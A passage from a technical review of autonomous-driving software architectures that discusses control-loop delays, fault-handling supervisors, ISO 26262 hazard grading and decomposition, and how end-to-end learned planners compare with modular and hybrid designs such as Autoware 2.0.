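| Autoware, slowest 1% | Perception to decision | At least 1,037 ms | At least 14.4 m |

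The rows aren't a ranking, because the systems do different jobs and the figures cover different parts of the loop. The two Autoware rows are the most useful to compare. With the average delay, the car stops 1.7 metres before the pedestrian, but in the slowest 1% of cases it hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h or more. Neither figure includes the brakes' response time.

### The case for one loop

A single loop is simpler to build and test because it has one delay to measure and no conflicting commands to resolve. With several loops, every module can meet its deadline while the overall response still comes too late, so Yano and Azumi argue that engineers have to analyse the complete path from sensor to actuator.

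A single loop also bases its decisions on one picture of the scene, whereas levels running at different speeds may use different ones. Suppose a slow level uses a picture that is a second old, while a fast level uses the latest image. In that second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s has moved from behind the van into the car's path. The slow level still plans to drive past at 50 km/h, and the fast level brakes. In NASREM and 4D/RCS, each module has only one superior, but that superior can still send an outdated order.

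There is also evidence that one loop can drive a car in simulation if it is fast enough. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) tested a single neural network that turns a camera image, the car's speed and a route command directly into driving commands. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed at least 92% of its routes. Performance dropped sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms it completed at most 8%. Each percentage comes from only 12 runs.

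Weng and Yun also saved time within the loop by using smaller images by default and switching to full resolution within 5 metres of a traffic light. Smaller images take less time to process, but the network runs more red lights with them because traffic lights are small. Compared with using small images all the time, switching cut red-light violations from 42 to 15, and the delay never exceeded 100 ms. The switch relied on perfect knowledge of where the lights were, though a map could supply most of that.

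This approach helps less with the pedestrian, because a map made in advance can show where the traffic lights are but not which parked van has a person behind it.

### The case for several loops

Layered control keeps each planner's work small enough to finish on time, so planning for long-term goals doesn't delay braking. In 4D/RCS, for example, each planner makes short plans and uses a limited map.

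The *SWIFT* experiments are the most direct test of separating slow work from fast work. On a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes, the version that waited for its world model scored 93.9 out of 100 and took 928 ms per decision. The version that ran the world model in the background took 198 ms, and scored 94.2 when the world model's output was 1 second old and 94.0 when it was 1.5 seconds old. The second processor alone doesn't explain the difference in speed, because even with it the first version would still have waited about 760 ms for the world model.

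This works only if the slow output stays useful until a newer one replaces it. Wang and colleagues express this as

$$T_p \ge T_u + \tau_w$$

where $T_p$ is how far ahead the world model learned to predict, $T_u$ is the time between updates and $\tau_w$ is the time each update takes. In their driving simulation the values were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.94 seconds, so the condition held with 0.06 seconds to spare. The same condition applies to any slow level that feeds a faster one. 4D/RCS meets it comfortably when a level plans ten times further ahead than its replanning interval.

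The fast part also needs current camera images. When Wang and colleagues removed these from its input and left only the older output of the world model, its success rate in emergency-braking tests fell from 88% to 62%. They didn't retrain the system to work without the images, so the drop may overstate how much the fast part depends on them. Still, the result fits the pedestrian example, since a world model last updated before the pedestrian appeared can't include that pedestrian.

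Scores on recorded scenes don't penalize a late response, so Wang and colleagues also added delays to the faster version in a simulator where the traffic keeps moving:

| Added delay | Driving score out of 100 | Successful routes out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 76 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50 | 110 |
| 1 s | 11 | 6 |

The system could hardly drive with a delay of 1 second, which is close to the delay it would have if it waited for the world model. This is strong evidence that slow computation shouldn't hold up fast decisions. But the results don't give a universal limit, because this system still completed some routes at 500 ms, while Weng and Yun's network nearly always failed at 200 ms. Both teams also made the system decide less often as they increased the delay, so their results can't separate the harm of deciding late from that of deciding less often.

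Other researchers also separate fast reactions from slower planning. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether remote computers could run driving software, allows 100 ms for reactive control and 300 ms for a slower planner. The 300 ms limit applies only if a controller in the car can take over within 100 ms. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, predicts that future designs will combine a slow planner that considers several possible futures with a fast filter that enforces safety.

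For a car in city traffic, the case for more than one loop is stronger than the case for a single loop, but it doesn't establish that a car needs five or six levels. The experiments with *SWIFT* needed only two speeds. Only the fast part chose the car's path, which also avoids most of the problem of conflicting orders.

### What to measure

The choice for a particular vehicle depends on its longest delays. Engineers could place a dummy pedestrian behind a van, reveal it at random moments in the software's cycle, and time how long the wheels take to start braking. They would then compare the longest delay with $L_{\max}$ for the shortest distance at which a pedestrian could appear in the vehicle's operational design domain. At 50 km/h, the car has 0.64 seconds to start braking if the pedestrian appears 25 metres away, but only 0.28 seconds at 20 metres. At 16 metres no software is fast enough,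 so the car has to approach the van more slowly.

The Autoware figures show that the average isn't a safe basis for this comparison. *Can the Cloud Drive?* allows the delay to exceed the limit only once in 100,000 times. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials with no late responses. They won't run that many with a dummy, but they could log the software's delay on every cycle and use the dummy to measure the remaining delay in the sensors and brakes. At ten cycles a second, 300,000 cycles take a little over eight hours.

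However, eight hours on an empty road would prove very little. Successive cycles aren't independent, and Yano and Azumi point out that computing time depends heavily on the scene, including the number of objects in it. They suggest modelling that effect explicitly and using probabilities only for the remaining variation. The log should cover the most crowded streets the vehicle will use, with separate results for each type of scene.

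If a single loop stays within the limit in all of them, a second loop would add complexity with little benefit to braking. If it doesn't, engineers can add a fast path and repeat the test with the same sensors, object detector and brakes. They should also record how old each level's data are, how often the two levels disagree, and how often the fast path brakes unnecessarily. A fast path that brakes for every plastic bag could cause more rear-end crashes than the number of frontal crashes it prevents.

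## Where fault detection and fallback should sit

If the computer that runs the fast braking path fails, that path no longer protects pedestrians, and another part of the car has to detect the failure and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Designers have proposed three places for this fault detection and fallback: inside every control level, in a MAPE-K manager above the driving system, or in a separate, simpler supervisor that can stop the car on its own.

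If the radar at a car's left rear corner fails on a motorway, the car can still drive, but it has to drive differently because it can't check the lane to its left before moving into it. If instead the main driving computer freezes while the car is in the fast lane at 110 km/h, something else has to drive the car. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) makes a similar distinction between continuing to drive with reduced abilities and only reaching a minimal risk condition. It adds that designers still make little use of this choice when they decide what hardware a vehicle needs.

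### Inside every control level

4D/RCS handles faults by replanning and by using prepared emergency actions, and each level reports its status to the level above. For example, when a left corner radar fails, the level that uses it reports the loss, and the level that chooses manoeuvres replans without any moves to the left.

The main attraction of handling faults inside the control loop is that the component that must change the plan already has the information to do it well. A manoeuvre planner can compare waiting behind a slow lorry with leaving at the next exit, whereas an outside monitor might only forbid the lane change. The response is also quick, which is why Berntzen and colleagues put fault handling inside their robot's control cycle.

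A frozen computer is much harder to handle, because if all the levels run on it, their emergency actions freeze too. Spreading the levels over several computers would help, but each level would then need to detect when its neighbour stops responding and control the vehicle without it.

### A manager over the driving system

A MAPE-K manager can detect combinations of faults that look harmless separately. For example, if the left corner radar fails while dirt covers the left camera, each sensor's diagnostics report only one fault, and the lane-change software might tolerate the loss of either sensor. A manager that monitors both can detect that the car has no view to the left.

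Carré's work applies this idea to cars under the name "self-safety". *Challenges for the Self-Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the aim as keeping a vehicle safe despite internal disturbances, such as malfunctions, and external ones, such as aggressive drivers. *Framework for Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a multi-layered control loop that engineers can add to existing architectures. *Methodology And Architecture For Safety Management* covers the design stage and uses the ARCADIA modelling method to trace safety requirements through to implementation.

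*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) reviews this framework and other ways for a vehicle to monitor itself. It describes Carré's loops as running alongside the driving components, with higher loops managing lower ones. Each stage is a microservice, a small program that engineers can deploy separately. The loops share models of the car's configuration, capabilities, goals, plans and surroundings. With the two faults above, the capability model would record the lost view, and the plan stage would rule out lane changes to the left.

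The published demonstration is one simple simulated scenario in which the framework affected the car's speed but not its steering. It shows that such a loop can run, but not that it would choose the right adaptation in traffic. The framework also can't help with the frozen computer unless the manager has its own hardware and another driving program to start, and a manager with both is already close to being a supervisor.

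### A separate supervisor

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, divide the driving intelligence into a nominal channel for everyday driving and a supervisor channel. The two channels contain three MAPE-K loops:

| Loop | Channel | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal | Drives the car, and performs a safety manoeuvre itself if it can |
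| 2 | Supervisor | Continuously plans a safe manoeuvre, and drives after a takeover |
| 3 | Supervisor | Checks the nominal channel and switches control to loop 2 |

When the main computer freezes, loop 3 detects the failure and disconnects the nominal channel. Loop 2 already has a manoeuvre ready. Stopping in the fast lane would be dangerous, so loop 2 might slow the car at 2 m/s² while moving it to the hard shoulder. From 110 km/h, that takes about 15 seconds and 230 metres. Loop 2 has to track the lanes and the traffic in them throughout, so even a "simple" supervisor has to do a fair amount of driving.

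Loop 3 decides when to take over by checking two sets of safety constraints. Internal constraints cover the condition of the nominal channel and the vehicle platform. For example, loop 3 can compare the path that the nominal channel planned with the path that the car is following. External constraints define which driving scenarios are acceptable:

$$ESC = \{\, d_t \mid \hat{R}(m_t, \Delta t) < R_{\max} \,\}$$

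Here $d_t$ is a driving scenario, $m_t$ is the part of it that the car observes, and $\hat{R}$ is the estimated risk over the next $\Delta t$ seconds. The scenario is acceptable while that risk stays below $R_{\max}$. The supervisor will interrupt normal driving if engineers set $R_{\max}$ too low, and may take over too late if they set it too high. Törngren and colleagues say a key lesson of their work is that it is difficult to derive constraints that cover every relevant hazard.

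A supervisor can use simpler, more predictable algorithms than the nominal channel, so engineers have a realistic chance of showing that the supervisor is safe. The nominal channel is too complex for that, particularly if it includes machine learning. Running two identical copies of the nominal channel wouldn't solve the problem, because the same doubts apply to both, and two different versions may disagree. A thesis presented by the Institut Louis Bachelier describes a related component called a "Safety-Bag", which sits between the control software and the actuators and runs safety checks while the vehicle operates.

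### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

To set an ASIL, ISO 26262's grade of rigour from A up to D, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

| Factor | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: the situation is very rare | E4: the situation is common |
| Controllability | C1: nearly everyone could prevent the harm | C3: many people couldn't prevent it |

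The standard provides a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM (quality management), for which the standard requires no special safety measures.

Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could be fatal (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). Nearly any driver with both hands on the wheel could steer back (C1), so the three numbers add up to 8 and the grade is ASIL B. If nobody is driving, the same drift is uncontrollable (C3), so the total is 10 and the grade is ASIL D.

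Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how car makers have relied on the driver to keep grades low. Their framework comes from the development of BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In an ordinary lane-keeping system, a violent steering movement is uncontrollable and calls for an ASIL D safety mechanism. A simple limit on steering force is enough, and it needs no cameras. Only gentle drifts remain, and because the driver can correct these, they usually get the label QM. (By the standard's table, C1 leads to QM only if the severity or exposure is also lower than in the motorway example.)

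This approach stops working at level 3 and above, because the design can't rely on a driver to correct the gentle drifts. The strict requirements then apply to every component that detects or responds to a dangerous situation, including perception.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between two independent parts and develop each part to a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become two B(D) requirements, where the letter in brackets records the original grade. The standard also allows C(D) with A(D), or D(D) with QM(D).

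| | Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The car brakes in time for a stationary vehicle in its lane | D |
| Part 1 | The driving software detects the vehicle with cameras and requests braking in time | B(D) |
| Part 2 | A separate unit detects the vehicle with a laser scanner and requests braking in time | B(D) |

Decomposition requires each of the two parts to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so a second unit that only reduced the impact wouldn't qualify. This is because a design mistake in one part does no harm unless the other part fails at the same time. Engineers therefore have to look for failures that could affect both parts. Mohan's overview of ISO 26262 lists separate clauses for decomposition and for this analysis of dependent failures.

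Engineers still have to integrate and test the two parts to ASIL D. The split doesn't lower the grade required of the brakes that both parts use, or change the limit on random hardware failures for the whole function.

A split that prevents missed braking can make false braking more likely. Either part can apply the brakes, so a mistake in one is enough to stop the car on an empty motorway. The split doesn't lower the grade of the car's requirement not to brake without cause, so each part has to meet that requirement in full.

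### What the two parts share

Suppose the car maker saves money by leaving out the laser scanner and sending the camera images to both parts. If the camera freezes on an image of an empty road, both parts will report that the road is clear. The car would hit the stationary vehicle even if two teams had written the two programs in different languages. A camera fault alone can now violate the original requirement, so the camera itself needs ASIL D.

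A shared knowledge base is easier to overlook than shared sensors or computers. Suppose the driving software and its supervisor have separate sensors and computers but read the same stored value for how hard the car can brake, 7 m/s². If the road is icy and the true value is 3 m/s², the car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 14, so both request braking too late. The K in MAPE-K and NASREM's global memory are both stores of this kind. A supervisor that reads from the same store as the driving software needs an independent check on any value that affects safety, or a cautious value of its own.

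Törngren and colleagues give the supervisor its own sensors and a simpler world model for this reason. But both channels use the same steering, brakes and power supply, and engineers design both from the same external constraints. If those constraints leave out a hazard, both channels may miss it. In the paper's design, neither channel has the task of detecting common-cause faults while the car is driving, so protection against them depends entirely on good practice during design.

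Werling and colleagues give an example that shows how much the independence assumption matters. A camera, a laser scanner and a radar vote on whether a pedestrian is ahead, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. With this rule, a mistake by one sensor can cause neither a missed stop nor a false one. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. From these results, Werling and colleagues estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if exactly two sensors miss the pedestrian or if all three do. If the sensors fail independently, the probabilities of these cases add up to

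$$p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1(1-p_2)p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2p_3 + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the calculation cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. But if heavy spray blinded two of the sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the vote would fail about ten times as often. A sample of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10% chance of including even one such event, so it is too small to test the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues make this assumption only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a later step for dependent performance.

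### More than two ways to drive

Nolte and colleagues call the supervisor design well argued, but they object that it seems able only to switch between normal and degraded driving. Neither mode suits the car with the failed corner radar. The car should carry on but stay out of the left lane, whereas normal driving would ignore the fault and degraded driving would stop the car unnecessarily on the hard shoulder.

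This objection is only partly right. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the nominal channel can drive more cautiously on its own, for example when sunlight dazzles the cameras. It could do the same for a radar fault that its own diagnostics detect. But the only signal it receives from the supervisor is an optional one showing that the supervisor is working. If only the supervisor detects a problem, it can either take control or let the nominal channel drive as before. A message from the supervisor restricting lane changes would fill much of this gap, but it would also give a faulty supervisor a new way to disrupt normal driving.

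Nolte and colleagues conclude that a car needs to adapt its tactical decisions to its remaining capabilities, and may also need a redundant fallback layer. Tactical decisions can take seconds, and at 110 km/h the car travels about 31 metres every second. Nolte and colleagues have helped develop capability monitoring, so they have a stake in the first part of their conclusion, but this doesn't affect the argument about timing.

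They also describe an intermediate design by Colwell and colleagues, in which health monitors narrow the operational design domain while the car is driving. For example, a car with a weak headlamp might no longer be allowed on unlit roads. A supervisor then selects a mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell and colleagues left the connection back to the driving algorithms for future work, although that is the part most needed in the corner radar example.

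The two motorway faults support using both approaches. The control levels are the best place to adapt a manoeuvre, and a separate supervisor is the best protection if those levels fail. A MAPE-K manager could work out which capabilities remain and pass the result to the planners, as long as the supervisor doesn't depend on it.

### What the comparisons found

A working group of companies and researchers favoured designs with supervisors. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarizes the group's report, which sorts designs into monolithic, symmetric and asymmetric types. The group judged them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety when nothing has broken. It found that the most suitable designs combined a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that monitors it and a "fallback" that takes over. These roles correspond closely to the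 three loops of Törngren and colleagues.

According to Fraunhofer, this pattern keeps the system available after a fault and makes ASIL decomposition effective, but making the parts sufficiently independent is a key challenge. The criteria were qualitative, so the result consists of expert judgements, not a comparison of failure rates. TTTech Auto, which started the community the group belongs to, supplies safety technology for cars and has a commercial interest in the subject.

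Sorokos, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Architectures for Automated Driving Systems*, focus on designs that change themselves while driving. They took their evaluation criteria from standards, research papers and a list of properties that a self-adaptive vehicle should have, then applied them to selected papers, using a level 3 highway pilot as the common case. They start from the premise that each design addresses a specific problem, often at a different level of abstraction, which makes the designs hard to compare and even harder to merge into one architecture. The study ends with gaps for further research rather than a design that is ready to build. It can help a designer find missing functions, but because it evaluates papers and not vehicles, it provides no evidence that self-adaptation prevents crashes.

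### Choosing what to monitor

Wherever fault handling sits, the car first has to detect that something is wrong. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe a process for choosing the performance indicators it needs for this, which are measurable quantities that show how well a part is working.

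Safety engineers start from hazards. For a car approaching a crosswalk, they might want to monitor the probability that it fails to detect a pedestrian. The car can't measure this directly, because it has no record of the pedestrians it missed. Experts on the perception software therefore suggest substitutes, such as uncertainty estimates from several neural networks, or the weather, time of day and vehicle speed.

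These experts also start from known faults and work upward. Sunlight, dirt or a plastic bag can block a camera, so they might add a flag that shows when its perception software is impaired. Overheating can also degrade the camera, so they might add its temperature. A processor that has failed completely can't report its own condition, so Schubert and colleagues suggest "heartbeat" monitoring on redundant hardware, where a second processor checks for a regular signal from the first. Detection therefore has to be partly inside the driving functions and partly outside them.

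Industry already uses system-wide monitors. Schubert and colleagues cite the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" is meant to assess the whole vehicle's health and coordinate its redundant subsystems.

The team developed its process in autotech.agil, a German project with about 40 institutions and four prototype vehicles. Defining clear roles helped the engineers specify the interfaces, but their records of decisions weren't fully traceable. The process doesn't set the thresholds at which an indicator counts as a fault, and the team found no easy way to include how a car should respond. These lessons are about how engineers work together, not how many faults the vehicles detected.

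### What the standards require

Rules for automated vehicles specify the result of a fallback more than which part should perform it. EU rules require a car that can no longer handle the driving task to start a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition (Kröger and Brettin, 2026, *Automated vehicles*). The two main safety standards both address fallback. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but perceive or decide badly.

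ASIL decomposition comes from ISO 26262 and doesn't solve the problem of imperfect perception. Werling and colleagues point out that the standard expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. No current perception system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, so some errors will remain. A supervisor that meets its ASIL can therefore still miss a pedestrian. Törngren and colleagues leave open whether a supervisor should try to catch the nominal channel's perception errors. More defensive perception might catch some of them but would also cause false alarms.

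The newest specification is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, April 2025). It covers design, testing and operation at levels 3 and 4. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as extending ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback. Ward, in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, calls it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. Ward's company, HORIBA MIRA, led the British delegation and sells training on the specification.

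The clause relevant to architects covers system design and contains requirements, recommendations and "example solutions". One example adapts tactical decisions to changes in the car's operational capabilities, much as Nolte and colleagues recommend. Because this design is only an example, a car maker can follow the specification without using it. The specification also covers the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, in which a maker would have to defend its choice of architecture. ISO's final draft exempted systems that were already on the road or in development before publication.

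The rules are much less detailed once the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a stop, from flash ice to a failed power supply, and warn that a minimal risk condition isn't necessarily safe. Under the EU rules, a fully automated car may leave that condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the car resumes driving. Neither explains in detail how to return to traffic.

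The car maker has a further reason to keep detailed diagnosis somewhere in the system. To stop the car, a supervisor only has to detect that the nominal channel has failed, but the operator has to find out why it failed. A car that stopped for ice may be able to continue once the road is clear, whereas one with a failing power supply may need a tow truck.

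## Whether learned driving systems still fit these architectures

End-to-end driving uses one trained model to both perceive and plan, which removes many of the boundaries between functions that all four general architectures depend on. This makes failures harder to diagnose, because no engineer defined the data inside the model. Several developers are now restoring some of those boundaries.

### From camera images to a path

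End-to-end driving is older than 4D/RCS. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces it to ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image directly into a steering direction.

The Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group (2026), in *AutoE2E*, describes a much larger open-source model. Its inputs are images from six cameras, taken now and at seven moments over the previous 3.5 seconds, plus a sharper front image, a detailed map, the chosen route and the car's own recent motion. Its output is an acceleration $a$ and a path curvature $\kappa$ for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Ordinary code then turns these into speeds $v$ and headings $\theta$:

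$$v_t = \max(v_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t,\ 0) \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the model outputs zero forward acceleration and a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The car turns about 11 degrees a second, with a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa$ = 2 m/s². From these numbers, an engineer can check whether the tyres can handle the manoeuvre, but not whether the model detected a cyclist on the inside of the bend.

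In a sense-plan-act design, that cyclist would appear in a list of objects that perception passes to the planner. A single network has no such list. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* explains that such a network also has no separate step for detecting lanes or traffic lights, and represents them only implicitly. The network usually still outputs a planned path for a separate controller to follow.

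Most training is by imitation. The model produces a path for a recorded moment, and the training software adjusts the model to reduce the difference between that path and the one the human drove. But when the model drives, a small error can put the car somewhere the human never was, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the model drive in simulation and correcting it from the positions it reaches. If it runs 1.2 metres wide in a bend, for example, a program with access to the map supplies a path back to the lane. Reinforcement learning instead rewards results such as progress and penalizes collisions. It needs no human recordings, but Kapse notes that it uses data less efficiently.

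### How much remains visible

Learned designs differ in how much an engineer can inspect between the sensors and the path:

| Design | What an engineer can inspect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | The inputs and the path | *AutoE2E* |
| Modules trained as a whole | Also detected objects, forecasts and road areas | UniAD |
| Hybrid | Also the work of a conventional planner or checker | Autoware's planned selector |

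UniAD, a research model from 2023, has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road and forecasting movement, followed by a learned planner. The planner uses the modules' internal features, so their visible outputs aren't a strict interface. The planner may respond to traces of a cyclist in the features when the tracker detects none, or fail to respond to a cyclist that the tracker does detect.

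A learned planner that reads objects from a separate perception system is a much smaller departure, and fits inside a 4D/RCS node without difficulty.

### What separate modules make possible

Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty motorway. In a modular system, engineers can tell from the log whether perception reported an object that wasn't there or the planner misjudged a real one. They can then repair the faulty part and test it with recorded inputs. With a single model, they can reproduce the braking but have no intermediate result to compare with what was actually on the road.

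Modules also let engineers set requirements for individual parts of the system. NIST's analysis of overtaking derived a required camera resolution from one step, which was recognizing a railway crossing sign. A single learned model has no separate sign detector that must meet that requirement, although engineers can still test whether the whole car stops at crossings.

Testing the whole car takes far more data than testing its parts separately. Werling and colleagues needed less data because they measured three sensors separately and combined the results, but this method can't be used with a single learned model. Such a model could also be at most one of the two independent parts in an ASIL decomposition.

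Schubert and colleagues give organizational reasons for keeping modules: separate teams can develop them, and a maker can update or replace one at a time. Retraining a single end-to-end model may change any part of its behaviour, so a maker that improves how the model merges also has to retest how it responds to pedestrians.

### What a bounding box leaves out

The best argument for end-to-end driving is that modules discard useful information. Kapse gives the example of an object detector that outputs only a box and a class label. A box labelled "van" leaves out the hazard lights, the half-open sliding door and the driver looking over one shoulder. Engineers can add a field for each of these, but only after someone has thought of it. NIST's hand-written rules for overtaking had the same problem.

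A learned planner with access to the images can use any detail that helps it predict what a good driver would do. According to Autoware's documentation, such a planner can also learn from human driving how to merge and give way, including local habits. A developer could adapt a London planner to Mumbai with new recordings instead of new rules. But the recordings also include bad habits, such as not stopping at stop signs.

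However, an interface that discards information before it reaches the planner can help, provided it discards the right information. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perception data passed to the planner made closed-loop driving substantially more robust. One plausible reason is that compression removes accidental cues. Learned planners are known to take shortcuts such as copying the driver's previous action, which predicts recorded driving well but doesn't teach the model when to brake.

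The other argument is that behaviour improves with data. Gao and colleagues tested this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model in use on the road. They froze the part that processes images, added an input for the route and trained the planning part further. They evaluated the model on 433 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real roads from recordings. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route.

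| Version | Scenes scoring zero | Left the road or route | At-fault front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human recordings | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After training on its own mistakes as well | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| The same, without a rule that limits speed behind other vehicles | 103 | 19 | 76 |

The first improvement is partly due to the new route input, since the shipped model couldn't turn at junctions. The second is better evidence for learning, and the last round of training took only about one hour on one graphics processor. But the kind of data mattered more than the amount, and neither longer training nor copying human speeds brought a measurable gain.

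The last row strongly supports a hybrid design. Front collisions rose fivefold without the speed rule, so this model needs a conventional controller around it to drive safely in traffic. The result doesn't show that a learned model can't brake well, because Gao and colleagues deliberately left braking to the rule and never trained the model to slow down.

### What happens when the planner changes

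Most published scores don't show whether modular or end-to-end driving is better. *AutoE2E* has only open-loop results, which compare the model's planned path with a human driver's recorded path without letting the model drive. The planned path was off by an average of 0.745 metres over three seconds. The model was given a route reconstructed from the lanes the human had driven, which may have made the task easier.

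Open-loop scores can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues report that a model called DrivoR scored 90.1 on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, while a model called py123d_garage scored slightly lower, at 88.6. In AlpaSim, where the model drives the car and its errors affect what happens next, DrivoR averaged 0.349 out of 1 and py123d_garage 0.774. py123d_garage had an advantage there because its developers had trained it in AlpaSim, but such a large gap could not be predicted from the open-loop scores.

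*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) offers a much cleaner comparison. It keeps UniAD's perception unchanged and replaces only the learned planner, trying 16 combinations of textbook methods. The best combination first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimizes steering and speed over three seconds while checking the car's position against the forecast positions of other vehicles.

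The test set was HUGSIM, a simulator with 436 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. Its score out of 100 combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. The table adds WA-JEPA, a different end-to-end system built around a learned world model:

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD with its own planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |
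| UniAD with the best textbook planner | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |

The textbook planner had access only to UniAD's explicit outputs, such as objects, forecasts and road areas. It still drove better than UniAD's learned planner, which could use the model's richer internal features. So information lost at the interface wasn't the main problem for this model. But seven of the 16 textbook planners scored below UniAD's own, so replacing a learned planner with a textbook one doesn't guarantee improvement.

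Look also located some of the faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault was in the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault. The textbook planner improved most on UniAD's planner with stationary and oncoming cars. It did no better with cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict the turn.

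WA-JEPA's higher mean suggests that a good end-to-end system can beat this hybrid. But WA-JEPA also differs from UniAD in its perception and training, so its lead can't be attributed to the lack of explicit interfaces. All three systems did badly in the extreme scenarios.

When perception is perfect, combining learning with rules looks better than learning alone. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark in which other vehicles react, a learned planner scored 69.2 on its own and 82.0 with rule-based refinement. Look's best conventional planner scored 79.3. All these planners received true object positions and a detailed map, so the scores don't show how well they would cope with a faulty detector.

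Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, is the usual closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.90 out of 100 and a success rate of 55% for its model. Success means finishing a route without any infraction, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains. The driving score gives partial credit, so a car that completes a route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light still gets 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%. The models in this comparison are all end-to-end, so it can't settle the debate over modular design.

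### What developers say they build

Companies that supply driving software describe hybrids of classical and learned systems. At a Japanese industry event in September 2026, Matt Cragun of NVIDIA presented a design in which a classical system and a learned reasoning system each generate paths, and an arbitration layer evaluates them in real time and selects one (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). To run the learned system in a car, NVIDIA compresses a model with 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion.

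TIER IV, the Japanese company that leads development of Autoware, also combines learned and rule-based components. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a learned model predicts other road users' movements and generates paths, and rule-based components are meant to keep the system interpretable and stable. These are design descriptions without crash rates, but they show that suppliers don't consider a learned planner sufficient by itself.

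### Autoware 2.0

The Autoware Foundation announced Autoware 2.0 on 2 November 2026 (Autoware Foundation, *News*), and TIER IV (2026) committed to leading the work the same day. The earlier version was a fixed pipeline from sensing to a planned path. End-to-end models skip or replace parts of such a pipeline, so they were hard to add.

Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* solves this by standardizing only the output. A generator is any module that outputs candidate paths, whether the old rule-based system, a learned planner or a single network that reads raw sensor data. A selector then picks one candidate for the controller to follow.

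According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, the selector first merges the candidates from all generators. A safety gate then removes any that exceed the vehicle's limits, cross a boundary marked on the map as uncrossable, or break traffic light or crosswalk rules. The selector ranks the rest by safety risk, source and optional quality measures, and sends the best one to the controller.

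Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane just before a red light. One learned candidate mounts the kerb to pass the van, another passes it on the road but runs the light, and a third waits behind it. The gate removes the first two, and the car waits. A simple rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane can supply a backup candidate.

The standard checks on that list don't include a general test for collisions with other vehicles, so avoiding them depends largely on how well the ranking estimates risk. If the gate and the planner both receive a green signal when the light is red, the gate will approve a path through the junction.

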